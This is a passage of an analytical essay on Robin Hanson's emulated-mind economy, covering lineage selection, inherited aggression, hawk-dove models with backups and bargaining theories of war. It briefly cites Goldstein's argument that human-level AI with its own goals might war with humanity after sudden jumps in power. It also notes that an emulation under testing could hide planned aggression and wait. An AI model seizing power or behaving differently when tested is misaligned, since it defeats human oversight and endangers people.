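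Experience may not keep accumulating, though. At 260 times human speed, a year's head start gives a lineage 260 years of practice. Hanson thinks emulations might go mad or lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. The lineage would then have to go back to younger saved states and lose some of what it had learned.

A head start also protects a lineage's wealth better than its jobs. Suppose the first lineage's lawyers earn just enough to cover their running cost of $1 an hour, and technicians then scan a lawyer who gets 2% more done in the same time. Lenders fund copies of her until the price of legal work has fallen by about 2%. The older lineage's lawyers now earn 98 cents an hour, which doesn't cover their running cost, so they all lose their jobs. Among biological humans, a lawyer who is 2% better takes only a few clients from her rivals, because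 she can't be copied.

This kind of replacement can happen before the newcomer's own savings grow, because whoever owns the hardware can load a different template as soon as it pays better, unless retraining or the loss of a trusted record costs more than the 2% gain. But if the older lineage owns the hardware, it collects rent from the newcomer's copies. It can then stay rich while almost vanishing from the population, so headcounts would be a poor guide to which lineage dominates.

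### Drift, outside ideas and niches

Copies begin identical but don't stay that way. Hanson himself expects an emulation in a family of a million to try hard to be different, including in its values. Suppose that each month a fraction m of a fast-growing lineage's wealth passes to members whose values have drifted towards slower growth. The share equation becomes

ds/dt = s(1−s)(g1−g2) − ms

and the drifted members end up with a share of m/(g1−g2), as long as m is the smaller of the two. If m is 1% a month and the growth advantage is 10 points, they hold 10% of the wealth. If the advantage is only 1 point, they eventually hold all of it.

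A lineage can reduce drift by starting each new copy from the same saved template, though the template's skills will slowly go out of date. Newly scanned people could also dilute the values that selection had favoured. In the market modelled in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), the entry of new agents stops selection from working. That would matter for emulations only if newcomers brought substantial wealth, since one more mind with modest savings would make little difference to an economy of billions.

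Ideas are harder to dismiss because they can spread without anyone making a copy. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* lists ways humanity might avoid subsistence incomes. One is that ideas persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them instead of having children. A commenter asks why having children can't also be a good way to spread ideas. Hanson argues that people also inherit their openness to outside ideas, so lineages that resist harmful ones should become more common. Rogers similarly points out that natural selection shapes the capacity for culture, and that a model that ignores culture may be only slightly less accurate.

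The problem with these replies is that selection is slow. Even with a growth advantage of 10 percentage points a month, a resistant lineage needs nearly eight years to go from 1% to 99% of the population, while a persuasive idea could reach every emulation in days. Copies also think alike, so an argument that convinces one will probably convince many of the others. As long as new persuasive ideas keep arriving, selection may never catch up.

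Niches would also preserve some variety. Blume and Easley describe their earlier result that firms' relative profitability depends on how capital is divided among them, so selection may not reach a stable outcome and inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. The best lineage of lawyers, for instance, would expand until legal fees fell and its growth advantage disappeared, leaving engineering to other lineages. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson thinks the small number of people behind most emulations would be varied enough for the whole economy. But niches protect differences in skill more than differences in values, since the lawyers and engineers could all be patient, hard-working and unafraid of deletion.

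Hanson argues in *Selection Is Coming*, an essay about aliens, that only very broad and strong coordination can stop selection, and that anything less creates a new environment to adapt to. If he is right, partial controls on copying wouldn't stop selection either.

The models of saving also assume secure ownership. Collins (2011) points out in *Consumption and fitness* that Hansson and Stuart implicitly assume savers can protect their property and pass it on. Suppose one patient lineage earns 3% a month and loses 4% to raids, while another earns the same but spends 1% on guards and loses nothing. The first shrinks by 1% a month and the second grows by 2%. A third lineage that earned 3% from work and another 2% from successful raids would outgrow both, so selection for long-run return doesn't necessarily favour peaceful lineages.

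## Whether emulated people would be aggressive

Raiding might benefit the raiders, but somebody would have to be willing to do it. An emulation would start with the scanned person's willingness to raid. Life as software could strengthen or weaken that willingness, and so could the people who decide whom to copy.

### What a copy inherits

Researchers usually estimate how much genes contribute to variation in aggression by comparing twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in aggression, researchers can use the difference to estimate roughly how much genes matter. *Continuity of Genetic Risk for Aggressive Behavior Across the Life-Course* (van der Laan, Morosoli-García and colleagues, 2021) reports that twin and family studies, mostly of children, attribute around 50% of the variation to genes. The estimate changes with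 the definition and the age group. *Genome-wide association data suggest ABCB1 and immune-related gene sets may be involved* cites a meta-analysis of 51 twin and adoption studies that attributed 32% of the variation in antisocial behaviour to genes. *Genetics of child aggression, a systematic review* cites estimates for aggression that rise from 18% to 47% within adolescence.

These percentages describe differences between people, and they matter more for children than for copies. Suppose one parent is 2 standard deviations more aggressive than average, which puts him in the top 2 or 3%, and the other parent is average. If genes explain half the variation and their effects simply add up, their children will on average be half a standard deviation above the mean. A copy of the aggressive parent starts 2 standard deviations above the mean, because it keeps the effects of his upbringing and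 experience as well as those of his genes.

Anyone choosing people to scan would learn almost nothing from their DNA about how aggressive they are. The largest genetic study of childhood aggression covered 87,485 people and found no single variant with a clear effect. Scores that combine many small genetic effects explained at most 0.44% of the differences in aggression among a group of Dutch seven-year-olds. Past behaviour is a much better guide, since most people stay about as aggressive relative to their peers from childhood to adulthood, according to research cited by van der Laan and colleagues.

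### Two kinds of aggression

The primatologist Richard Wrangham distinguishes reactive aggression, an impulsive response to a threat or provocation, from proactive aggression, a planned attack for some gain. In *Two types of aggression in human evolution* (2017), he argues that humans have a low propensity for reactive aggression but, like chimpanzees and unlike bonobos, are more prone to proactive aggression than many primates are.

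Wrangham (2019), in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, reports that people physically fight within their own groups 100 to 1,000 times less often than wild chimpanzees and bonobos do. But mobile hunter-gatherers die in conflicts between groups at a rate of the same order of magnitude as chimpanzees.

His explanation is that language let weaker men plan together to kill bullies, and that these killings removed the most hot-tempered men over some 300,000 years. If so, people are calm partly because their ancestors were good at planned violence. The evidence for this history is indirect and comes largely from bones. Early *Homo sapiens* had the short faces and small teeth that also distinguish domesticated animals from wild ones. Wrangham concedes that the timing of language is speculative. The comparison with living apes doesn't depend on this explanation.

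Wrangham told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that planned and reactive aggression use the same brain regions but different wiring between them, so natural selection can change one without the other. Breeders can produce rats with more planned aggression and less reactive aggression. Selection among emulations could do the same, so a workforce that never loses its temper might still contain people who would attack for profit.

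### How much the surroundings matter

Gómez, Verdú and colleagues (2016), in *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence*, collected causes of death for 1,024 mammal species and more than 600 human populations, from the Palaeolithic to the present. For each, they calculated the share of deaths caused by members of the same species, including infanticide, murder, execution and war. The average for mammals was 0.30%. They predicted a human figure of 2.0% from the mammal family tree and the figures for related species.

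Humans belong to an unusually violent branch of the mammals, though some other species are far more violent than humans. *The evolutionary level of human violence* (2016), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, reports that over 19% of meerkats are killed by other meerkats.

Lethal violence in prehistoric human populations was close to the 2% prediction. Most later periods were more violent, until lethal violence fell markedly in the modern age, and state societies are now below the prediction. Gómez and colleagues warn that populations within each period varied widely. Still, human brains can't have changed much in a few centuries, so institutions must account for most of the recent fall. An emulation of a peaceful Swede would be a copy of someone who has lived under Swedish law, and it might not be peaceful without any law.

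Crowding is probably not a reason to expect violence. Hanson imagines billions of fast, tiny emulations living in one high-rise building. In the human data, the most violent periods had lower population densities than the modern age, and Gómez and colleagues suspect that peace allowed people to live so close together.

### A few people commit most of the violence

People differ greatly in how violent they are, and population averages hide this. In *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime convictions*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) used national registers to count violent crime convictions from 1973 to 2004 among 2,393,765 people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980.

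| Violent convictions | People | Share of population | Share of all violent convictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 69,300 | 2.9% | 36.8% |
| 3 to 10 | 21,530 | 0.9% | 43.4% |
| 11 or more | 2,812 | 0.1% | 19.8% |

The people with three or more convictions make up 1.0% of the population and account for 63.2% of the convictions, while 96.1% of the population had none. Convictions are an imperfect measure because many assaults never reach a court, and police may watch known offenders more closely. The study also leaves out sexual offences. But these problems would have to be very large to overturn the basic finding.

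In a human society of millions, close to 1% of people will be persistently violent. The share among emulations could be quite different, because most would be copies of a few people. Suppose 36 people, chosen at random, each supply an equal share of all emulations. There is a 70% chance that none of them is a persistent offender. Otherwise, the copies of each offender make up nearly 3% of the population. If one offender's copies happened to get a third of all the jobs, a third of the population would start out with his temperament. Nobody could predict from the human average which of these would happen, so the choice of people to copy matters more than what humans are like in general.

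### Whom employers would choose

The choice of whom to copy wouldn't be random. Hanson advises anyone hoping to have many copies to ask whether they can get along with people like themselves. Someone who starts fights at work would be a poor investment, and a lender could find out about that history.

Checking criminal records would remove many of the worst risks. In the Swedish data, just over three-quarters of the persistent offenders had their first violent conviction before they turned 24. Medical records would also help, since 60% of people with 11 or more violent convictions had a hospital diagnosis of a substance use disorder, compared with 1.6% of matched people with no violent convictions.

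Rejecting people with severe mental illness would achieve much less. *Genetic and environmental determinants of violence risk in psychotic disorders*, also based on Swedish registers, found violent convictions in 23% of people with schizophrenia, 11% of those with bipolar disorder and 3% of healthy controls. But these illnesses are rare. The percentages imply that roughly 76,500 people had violent convictions, and only about 5% of them had either diagnosis.

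Selecting for ability might also reduce violence. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) note that research has consistently linked lower cognitive ability to violence. They used data on 700,514 Swedish men to examine whether family background explains the link. Whatever the explanation, a lender who chooses able people will tend to choose less violent ones, as long as the link holds.

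But all of this works best against reactive aggression, the hot-tempered kind. *Cardiac Autonomic Function and Psychological Characteristics of Heterosexual Female Perpetrators* links reactive aggression to impaired executive function (the ability to plan and control oneself) and planned aggression to normal executive function. *Honor in the Wild*, drawing on Wrangham, adds that self-control made humans less prone to reactive aggression but more capable of planned aggression. An employer who picks people for self-control is therefore picking people who could carry out a planned attack well, whether or not they would want to.

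Employers may not try to screen out planned aggression. Lenders want repayment, and a lineage that steals successfully can repay them. The pliable people whom investors would favour aren't necessarily gentle either, since they will adopt whatever values the job requires. Armies would also choose people to copy, and would look for different traits.

### Errors in copying emotions

The discussion so far assumes that an emulation has the same temperament as the original. An early one might not, because its builders could get the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong. The madness that Hanson predicts in such cases would be hard to miss, but smaller errors could go unnoticed. An emulation whose stress response faded a little too slowly might work well for months and still be much quicker to anger than the original.

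If a template had a fault of this kind, every copy would have it. A disorder that affects one human in a million would therefore affect all or none of a million copies of one template.

Copying also makes such faults easier to find, because a company can test the same mind repeatedly from one saved state. If it subjects fresh copies to 3,000 different provocations and none responds with an attack, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of attack is below 1 in 1,000 provocations. That is far better evidence than anyone has about a human job applicant, but it might not be enough. If a billion copies each faced one such provocation a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean nearly a million attacks a day.

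Tests like these are also better at catching reactive aggression than planned aggression. A copy that can plan an attack can probably work out that it might be in a test, and wait. It wouldn't remember earlier tests, which helps the company, but it would still know that companies run them. The company would also be deliberately provoking and then deleting thousands of copies that may be conscious people.

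### Isolation and speed

Hanson thinks an emulation with no connection to the world would probably go crazy or attempt suicide. Crude eyes, ears and fingers might be enough to prevent this, so complete isolation should be easy to avoid.

Social isolation is harder to avoid because emulations would run at different speeds. If a human took ten seconds to answer a question, an emulation running at 260 times human speed would experience a 43-minute wait. It could correspond with humans but not have an ordinary friendship with them. Hanson expects communities of emulations to settle on common speeds, which makes sense for work but would separate fast emulations from slow ones and from humans.

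This also worries him because, he observes, violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture than between groups that live mixed together. Short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but they have close friends who are tall. He advises letting emulations live, work and trade among humans as fully as possible. Laws can integrate housing and jobs, but they can't make humans and emulations feel like neighbors when their speeds differ by a factor of 260.

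Even emulations running at the same speed might find it harder to trust one another. People often notice unconscious signs of lying in a face, and Hanson points out that emulations may have more conscious control over their expressions. Someone who can't tell a bluff from a real threat may attack unnecessarily.

### Unequal power

Hanson writes that strong hierarchies might develop and that some emulations might be "gods" compared with others. Some critics regard this as the main danger. They argue that human morality is a set of habits for getting along with people of roughly equal strength, and that it becomes unreliable when one party is thousands of times more capable. Emulations are easy to upgrade, so people who were equals when scanned could quickly become this unequal.

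Wrangham's account of human evolution supports part of this. In most primate species that live in mixed groups, the top male gets there by beating the others one at a time. In human groups a coalition can stop him, because no man is strong enough to fight everyone else at once. Let s be one lineage's share of all fighting power and q the fraction of the others' power that joins a coalition against it. The coalition is stronger if

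q(1 − s) > s, or s < q/(1 + q)

If everyone else joins forces against a lineage, they can restrain it as long as it has less than half of the total power. If only a fifth of the others' power joins, a lineage with more than a sixth of the total is too strong to restrain. No individual in a hunter-gatherer band of 25 to 50 people comes near either limit, but a lineage that can buy hardware and fill it with copies could pass both.

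The best evidence against aggression is that people cooperate well with near-equals, including strangers. Many emulations would be near-equals. Copies of one template begin with identical abilities, and competing lineages that rent the same hardware and run at a standard speed would differ in wealth but not much in kind. Large differences in power also need not lead to killing. Police and armies in modern states are vastly stronger than any citizen, yet lethal violence there is low by historical standards.

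However, governments depend on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, and a government that goes too far may face an uprising. Someone who keeps emulations on a private server depends on them much less and has little to fear from them, since he can switch them off. The critics' argument is therefore more convincing about owners and the emulations they hold than about lineages that trade with one another. We have little direct evidence in either case, because no human has ever been thousands of times more capable than another.

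### What backups would do

Fear of death restrains many people who have no moral objection to fighting, and backups would remove much of that fear. Whether this made emulations more aggressive over time would depend on which habits benefited them most. The hawk-dove game, which grew out of work by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973, is a simple way to work this out.

Two rivals meet over a prize worth V. A "hawk" fights for it, and a "dove" gives way if the other side attacks. Two hawks have an even chance of winning, and the loser pays a cost C. Two doves are equally likely to get the prize. The average gains are:

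- hawk against hawk: (V − C)/2
- hawk against dove: V for the hawk and 0 for the dove
- dove against dove: V/2

If a share p of the population are hawks, a hawk's average gain per contest exceeds a dove's by

(V − pC)/2

Hawks gain more than doves while hawks are rare, and less once they are common. If lineages that gain more make more copies, the share of hawks settles at p = V/C, where V is the value of the prize and C is the harm from losing a fight. At that share, hawks and doves gain equally. But if C is no greater than V, everyone becomes a hawk.

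The values below are only illustrative, since nobody knows what V and C would be for emulations. Let V, the value of the prize, be 2. Without backups, losing a fight could mean permanent death, so let C be 10. With backups, the loser forfeits a body and the memories since its last save, so let C be 3. The last row of the table adds an expected fine of 0.7 each time a hawk attacks, for instance a fine of 7 that the police impose one time in ten.

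| | Share of hawks | Contests that become fights | Average gain per contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backups (C = 10) | 20% | 4% | 0.80 |
| Backups (C = 3) | 67% | 44% | 0.33 |
| Backups and fines | 20% | 4% | 0.80 |

Backups make each fight less harmful but fights eleven times as common, so the total damage more than triples and everyone ends up worse off. A modest fine would undo this. With an expected fine of F per attack, the share of hawks becomes (V − 2F)/C, so a fine averaging 1 per attack would eliminate hawks.

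In a footnote, Hanson suggests holding all copies of a person responsible for what any one of them does, with fines where possible and insurance within the family. He calls this arrangement viable but perhaps not the best. The penalty would have to take something the attacker can't restore from a backup, such as money. The rule would give each family of copies a reason to control its aggressive members, but it would also punish copies that did nothing wrong.

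Backups might reduce aggression in two ways that the table leaves out. First, killing a rival achieves less if its friends can restore it the next day, so the value of winning (V) may shrink along with the harm from losing a fight (C). If V falls from 2 to 1 while C falls from 10 to 3, the share of hawks rises only from 20% to 33%, and if V falls to 0.6, the share stays at 20%. Second, someone who isn't afraid of dying has less reason to lash out in fear. Both effects depend on the backup being safe, and a serious attacker would try to destroy it.

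The change would also take time. Suppose one unit in the game is 1% of a lineage's wealth and hawks start as 1% of the population. With V = 2 and C = 3, hawks would need about 670 contests to reach half the population. That would take 55 years at one contest a month but less than two years at one a day.

### Lineages that fight back

The basic game assumes that everyone either always attacks or always gives way. Most people instead leave others alone but fight if someone attacks them. Maynard Smith and Price included animals like this in their original work and called them retaliators.

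If everyone is a retaliator, nobody fights, and each gains V/2 per contest. A hawk among them must fight every time and averages (V − C)/2, which is always less than V/2. With backups and the same numbers as before, a retaliator gains 1 per contest and a hawk loses 0.5 on average. So even if backups make fights less harmful, hawks need not take over, as long as enough of their targets fight back.

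Doves are what can undo this. They do as well as retaliators while there are no hawks, so nothing stops their numbers from drifting upwards. Hawks can then invade once the share of doves passes

C/(V + C)

which is 83% without backups and 60% with them. This makes it risky to staff an economy with the most docile people available. Employers would be choosing doves because they make good colleagues, and if doves supplied more than 60% of the copies, a few calm people who attack only for gain could start to spread. A police force could prevent this by hitting back on the doves' behalf, but its own officers could not be doves.

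## When fighting pays better than growing

Players in the hawk-dove game don't have to think, because habits spread or die out according to how well they work. But a lineage rich enough to raise an army would first compare what it expects to own after a war with what it expects to own if it keeps making copies. It might attack even if none of its members were hot-tempered.

Two lineages that share a market already have a motive to fight. In the wage model, each earns about $940 an hour for every original worker, while a sole survivor would earn $2,500. With an even chance of surviving, each can expect $1,250 on average before the costs of war, so fighting beats competing if the war costs the winner less than a quarter of its earnings. The two could get $1,250 each without a war by agreeing to make no more copies between them than a single lineage would. But each would then gain by secretly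 making more, so the agreement depends on trust.

### The case for growth

Hanson thinks emulation has no clear military implications. His view depends on treating soldiers as workers, so that emulation makes an army cheaper in the same way it makes a law firm cheaper. A commander who loses a backed-up soldier loses a body and hardware, but no experience or skill. Hanson says we can infer little from this about two more basic matters: whether attacking costs more than defending, and how fast a side can build up its forces compared with how fast its economy grows.

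He is right that the odds don't change if both sides can field ten times as many soldiers for the same money. But cheaper soldiers also make war less expensive for both sides, and that expense is part of what deters them from fighting.

Copying also affects how fast a lineage could build up its military, which is his second point. A lineage that has trained one soldier can switch machines from running lawyers to running copies of her within an hour. Factories would still have to make weapons and robot bodies, so the lineage couldn't arm itself instantly. But the lineages that grow fastest could probably also arm fastest, and their rivals would know this.

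Hanson also generally prefers growth to fighting. In his 2019 blog post *Expand vs Fight in Social Justice, Fertility, Bioconservatism, & AI Risk*, he draws a curve showing the best available combinations of what one group gets and what everyone else gets. A group can push the whole curve outwards, which helps others too, or move along it to gain at their expense. He wants people to praise pushing the curve outwards and demand a justification for moving along it, though he accepts some fighting back against those who start a fight.

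This is advice about how to behave, not a prediction of what lineages would do. It also assumes an ideal market with strong property rights, where people make every worthwhile trade. In such a market, he writes, all the expansions have happened and "only fights remain". An economy of emulations with no room left to grow would be in the same position.

Hanson doesn't rule out war. When a reader of Overcoming Bias asked why he was so sceptical that disruptive technology would lead to war, he answered that he had called war "not inevitable", which is different from impossible. *Big war remains possible* (Hanson 2019) describes a poll in which most of his Twitter followers expected war to decline over the next 80 years, but Hanson thinks a big war could still happen.

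His chapter summary for *The Age of Em* gives reasons to expect more war and reasons to expect less. Emulations would be poor, which suggests more war, and mentally old, which suggests less. They would live in a few big cities, which suggests fewer small wars but more big ones. Even with backups, they would fear war's destruction.

Human history offers some support, though thin, for the points about poverty and age. *War* (Peter 2013), a blog review of Azar Gat's book *War in Human Civilization*, discusses the idea that war has become less profitable and that wealth makes people less willing to take risks. Emulations on subsistence wages would not be restrained by wealth. *World Peace, Thanks To Old Men?* compares countries by their ratio of young men to older ones and predicts less war as the ratio falls. The prediction assumes that an aging country will come to resemble countries that already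 have older populations. Hanson expects most emulations to have a subjective age of 50 or more, but they would also face much more competition for work than most 50-year-olds do now.

### Why rational sides would ever fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so it is puzzling that sensible leaders ever choose it. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon 1995) shows that, under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer to war.

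Let p be A's chance of winning and d the fraction of everything that a war would destroy, and suppose the winner takes whatever is left. Then A can expect a fraction p(1 − d) of the original total from fighting, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both do better under any peaceful division that gives A a share x, where

p(1 − d) < x < 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

The width of this range is d, the fraction that war would destroy. With even odds and 30% destruction, any division that gives A between 35% and 65% leaves both sides better off than war would.

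Fearon concludes that essentially two things can stop rational sides from agreeing on such a division. One is private information, since each side may know things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and may gain by bluffing. If A puts its own chance of winning at a and B puts its own at b, no division satisfies both when

(a + b)(1 − d) > 1

If fighting destroys 30% of the resources at stake, two equally confident sides would have to be very overconfident to both choose it, each believing it had a better than 71% chance of winning.

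The other obstacle is that one side may be unable to commit to keeping its promises. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers a side that is weak now but growing stronger. To avoid a war, it has to promise its opponent at least as much as the opponent could secure by fighting. Once it is strong, it will want to break that promise, and if power shifts far and fast enough, it certainly will. The opponent foresees this and fights before the other side becomes strong.

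Powell argues that even disputes over a prize nobody can divide, such as control of the only power grid in a city, are commitment problems. The two sides could draw lots for the grid and avoid a war if each trusted the other to accept losing.

### A slower lineage and a faster one

Suppose lineages A and B hold 50 units of hardware each. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy 30% of the hardware and leave 70 units for the winner. A's holdings grow by 5% a month and B's by 10%.

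| | A's units | B's units | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After 24 months of peace | 161 | 492 | 25% |
| 24 months after a war that A wins | 226 | 0 | 100% |
| 24 months after a war that B wins | 0 | 689 | 0% |
| Average of the two wars | 113 | 345 | 50% |

If A wants as much hardware as possible, it keeps the peace, because peace leaves it with 161 units and war with an average of 113. If A cares about its share of the total, it attacks, because it can expect half after a war but only a quarter after two years of peace. B has done nothing hostile, but its faster copying gives A a reason to start a preventive war, which is a war fought now because A expects to be weaker later.

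The first result holds for any growth rates. As long as each side's chance of winning matches its share of the hardware, a war reduces what each side can expect to have by 30%. So unequal growth alone does not give a lineage that counts only its own units a reason to fight.

But lineages have good reasons to care about their share of the total. If two lineages want the same land or energy, the richer one can outbid the other. A larger share also makes a lineage harder to attack. Natural selection works on shares as well. The equation for how one lineage displaces another contains their growth rates and shares but not the total, so shrinking the total by 30% in a war doesn't by itself change the result. Selection therefore won't weed out lineages that care about their share just because their wars are wasteful.

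A cautious lineage would be less willing to fight, because war gives A an even chance of ending with nothing. A lineage with the logarithmic values that Hanson thinks selection may favour would never take that risk just for a larger share, but it might if it feared an attack. If A thinks there is a chance q that B will seize all of A's hardware before the 24 months are up, peace is worth 161(1 − q) units on average, which is less than the 113 from war when q is above 30%. A lineage that cares only about surviving would attack if it put q above 50%, since an immediate war gives it even odds of survival.

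Whether A should be afraid depends on how much size helps in a war. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of total holdings, B would lose 30% of its holdings on average by attacking at month 24, just as it would today. But a larger army's advantage may be more than proportional to its size, because several of its soldiers can attack one enemy. If the odds follow the squares of the two sides' holdings, B would have a 90% chance of winning at month 24, and would gain on average by attacking if the war destroyed less than about a sixth of everything.

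### What the faster lineage could offer

Under one possible settlement, A would lend all its hardware to B at 10% a month, leaving neither side worse off than under peace. The 100 units would grow to 985 in 24 months, and each lineage would own half. B would have the same 492 units it would have had anyway, and A would have three times as many as it could have grown alone.

However, B would be running every machine by then and would owe A 492 units. A would need a court or an army stronger than B to collect the debt. If B is better at growing, A gains more from lending to it but also depends more on B's honesty.

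B could instead hand over 25 of its 50 units of hardware today, which would leave the two lineages with equal holdings after 24 months. But A would start with three-quarters of the hardware and could use it to attack immediately. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives the Golan Heights in the 1967 war as a human example of this problem. Whoever held the high ground would gain a decisive military advantage, so the two sides couldn't bargain over it as they might over money.

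B could also agree to grow more slowly, but it can expect 345 units from a war now, so it wouldn't voluntarily cut its growth below about 8.4% a month. Even at that rate, A's share would fall to 32%, so B would rather fight than agree to leave A with half.

Goldstein writes about conflict between humans and AI systems that have roughly human-level power and their own goals. He argues that such a war is relatively likely because the two sides would struggle to measure each other's strength, AI could gain power in sudden jumps, and they would share few of the customary limits, such as sparing civilians, that keep human wars from becoming total. Among emulations, copying faster than a rival would raise the risk of war in the same way as the jumps in AI power he describes.

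### When small changes reverse the decision

Even if A cares only about how many units it can expect at month 24, several changes to the example would make it attack.

| Change to the example | Expected units from peace | Expected units from war now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 161 | 113 |
| The total amount of hardware can't grow | 25 | 35 |
| A wins B's methods and then grows 10% a month | 161 | 345 |
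| Peace requires guards, costing 2 points of growth a month | 102 | 113 |
| A strikes by surprise and has an 80% chance of winning | 161 | 181 |
| War destroys only 5% of everything | 161 | 153 |

In the second row, the shares change as before, but B grows by outbidding A for a fixed stock of hardware. A now expects to shrink, and war is better for A on average if it looks more than about 13 months ahead. A could avoid shrinking by renting its hardware to B instead of selling it, and would then be safe for as long as somebody enforced its property rights. Fixed resources are therefore much more dangerous where ownership is weak. In an expanding economy, even the slower lineage has more to lose each month.

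The third row depends on why B grows faster. If B has better cooling or a better way to organise work, A could seize the method, or buy it for less than a war would cost if B were willing to sell. If B grows faster because its copies accept lower pay, A could gain this advantage only by running B's templates in place of its own, which would achieve little for a lineage that wants its own kind to prevail.

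The fourth row assumes that the winner would no longer need guards. *The Causes of War* (Slantchev, 2005) lists the costs of peace among four reasons why fully rational sides might fight. In the example, war is the better choice for A over two years if guards take more than about 1.6 points off its monthly growth. Over five years, 0.6 points would be enough, because the lost growth keeps adding up while the 30% loss from war happens only once. B has much the same reason to attack, so both sides might want to end an armed peace that neither would have chosen.

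Surprise can be dangerous even if neither side is growing. Suppose two lineages have 100 units between them, and whoever strikes first has an 80% chance of winning. Either lineage can expect 56 units from striking first, and no division gives both that much. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain, drawing on Powell, that a first-strike advantage works like a large and rapid shift in power, because a side that holds back lets the advantage pass to its opponent. If emulations ran hundreds of times faster than humans, they could plan an attack in minutes of human time, though they couldn't move trucks or missiles any faster.

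### Speed

If one country's economy grew by 5% a year and another's by 10%, the slower one's share of their combined output would take 24 years to fall from half to a quarter. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts between states exceedingly rare. Such shifts could be common between lineages of emulated minds. If the economy doubled every month and one lineage grew a tenth more slowly than another, the slower lineage's share would fall from half to a quarter in about 16 months.

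Goldstein quotes the political scientist Jack Levy, who says that a fast shift in power leaves the declining side less time to build up its strength, find allies or reach an accommodation. Levy adds that leaders may take the speed of a rival's rise as a sign of how far ahead it will eventually get. Goldstein also notes that, according to a 1996 paper by Fearon, rational sides can still avoid war by bargaining when power shifts continuously instead of in jumps.

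How gradual the shift has to be depends on how patient the declining side is. Suppose A and B live off a power station that yields 100 units of income a month, and a war would cut this to 70 for good. With even odds, A can secure an average of 35 a month by fighting now. If B's soldiers are improving, A's odds will be worse next month, and B will then offer A only what it could still win. B therefore has to make up the whole difference this month, and it can't hand over more than the 100 units the station yields. If r is the monthly interest rate at which A discounts the future, B can keep the peace as long as A's odds fall in that month by less than about

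0.93 × r

If A discounts the future at 5% a month, B can compensate it for a fall of up to 4.6 percentage points in its odds of winning. At 1%, B can't compensate it for a fall of even one point. In the two-lineage example, A's odds fall by about 1.2 points in the first month if they match its share of the holdings. A would therefore accept compensation rather than fight if its rate were 5%, but would fight if it were 1%.

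This weakens the case for growth, because competition among lineages should favour patience, and the patient lineages that invest well would also worry most about where they will stand in ten years. Poverty would add to the problem, because if B's income barely covers its running costs, it can't hand over a month's income without switching off its own copies.

However, fast growth discourages long wars. If A and B each double every month in peacetime, a war that stops all growth for three months leaves them with an eighth of what they would have had, minus the hardware it destroys. A lineage that measures success by its number of units would fight only if it expected to win within days, but one that measures success by its share of the total wouldn't be deterred, as long as the war stopped its rival's growth too.

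### Secrecy

Emulations could hide their strength more easily than countries can. A lineage could store a million trained soldiers as one template and a list of machines to load it onto. An enemy that photographed every building would learn roughly how much hardware was there, but not what that hardware could be running tomorrow. Bluffing would be easy for the same reason.

Emulations can also share secrets in a way that humans can't. *The Age of Em* describes a "safe" into which two emulations each put a copy. The copies can examine secret information together, but they can send out only a single yes or no and are then deleted. B could show its war plans to A's copy, which could report that A would lose without revealing anything else. This would help when B is stronger and wants A to know it, but less so if B could fake the plans. A's copy would also have to accept being deleted afterwards.

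Better information can't solve the commitment problem, though. In the two-lineage example, A and B agree on the odds, the growth rates and the damage. A decides to fight because it knows exactly how fast B will grow.

### Taking hardware intact

The range of settlements is only as wide as the destruction a war would cause. At 30% destruction, a lineage that counts units attacks if it thinks its chance of winning is above 71%. At 5% destruction, the threshold falls to 53%, so ordinary overconfidence could start a war. An attacker that took over a rival's computers without damaging them could keep destruction close to zero.

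Human history suggests that whether fighting pays depends heavily on how easily things can be taken. Caplan, on Econlib, quotes Hanson's explanation of why war increased and later decreased. Foragers had few goods worth taking, and their enemies lived far away in unpredictable places. As people settled more densely, attackers could find and reach them more easily. A city full of emulation hardware is valuable and can't move, so it resembles a farming village more than a forager camp. The minds in it could escape over a communication line if they had other hardware to run on.

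Hanson's 1994 essay suggests that emulations might keep their brains in "skulls" that self-destruct on command or if someone breaks in. He meant this as a defence against thieves, but it could also deter war. If all the loser's hardware destroyed itself, the winner in the example would have at most its own 50 units, so an even chance of winning would be worth at most 25. No lineage that wanted more hardware would start such a war. The threat would do much less to deter a lineage that feared being overtaken, because that lineage wants its rival's hardware destroyed.

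### Wars that settle nothing

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that the usual theory of preventive war doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. If A wins some battles and then makes peace, B can start growing again, and its promises are no more trustworthy than before.

Copying makes this objection stronger. Suppose A wins 69 of the 70 remaining units and leaves B with one. B still grows by 10% a month and A by 5%, so B catches up in 91 months, or about seven and a half years. If even one of B's templates survives with an ally who will lend it hardware, A's victory only postpones the problem. To end the threat, A would have to destroy every copy of B's templates or control B permanently. Both are harder than winning a battle, so A's chance of ending the threat may be well below 50%. If A tries anyway, it has a reason to fight without limit.

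### When other lineages are watching

If only two lineages exist, the winner of a war between them ends up with everything. When there are more, the others can stay out of the war and keep growing. Suppose some bystanders also start with 50 units each and grow by 10% a month. The table gives A's expected share of the total after 24 months.

| Bystanders | A's share after peace | A's expected share after attacking B |
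|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 14.1% | 15.7% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| 8 | 3.5% | 2.7% |

With two or more bystanders, A keeps the peace even if it cares only about its share, because most of the benefit of damaging a rival goes to the bystanders. This may be the strongest argument for growing rather than fighting. Hanson expects most wages to go to about 1,000 lineages, and with that many competitors, attacking one of them to slow the decline of one's own share would be pointless.

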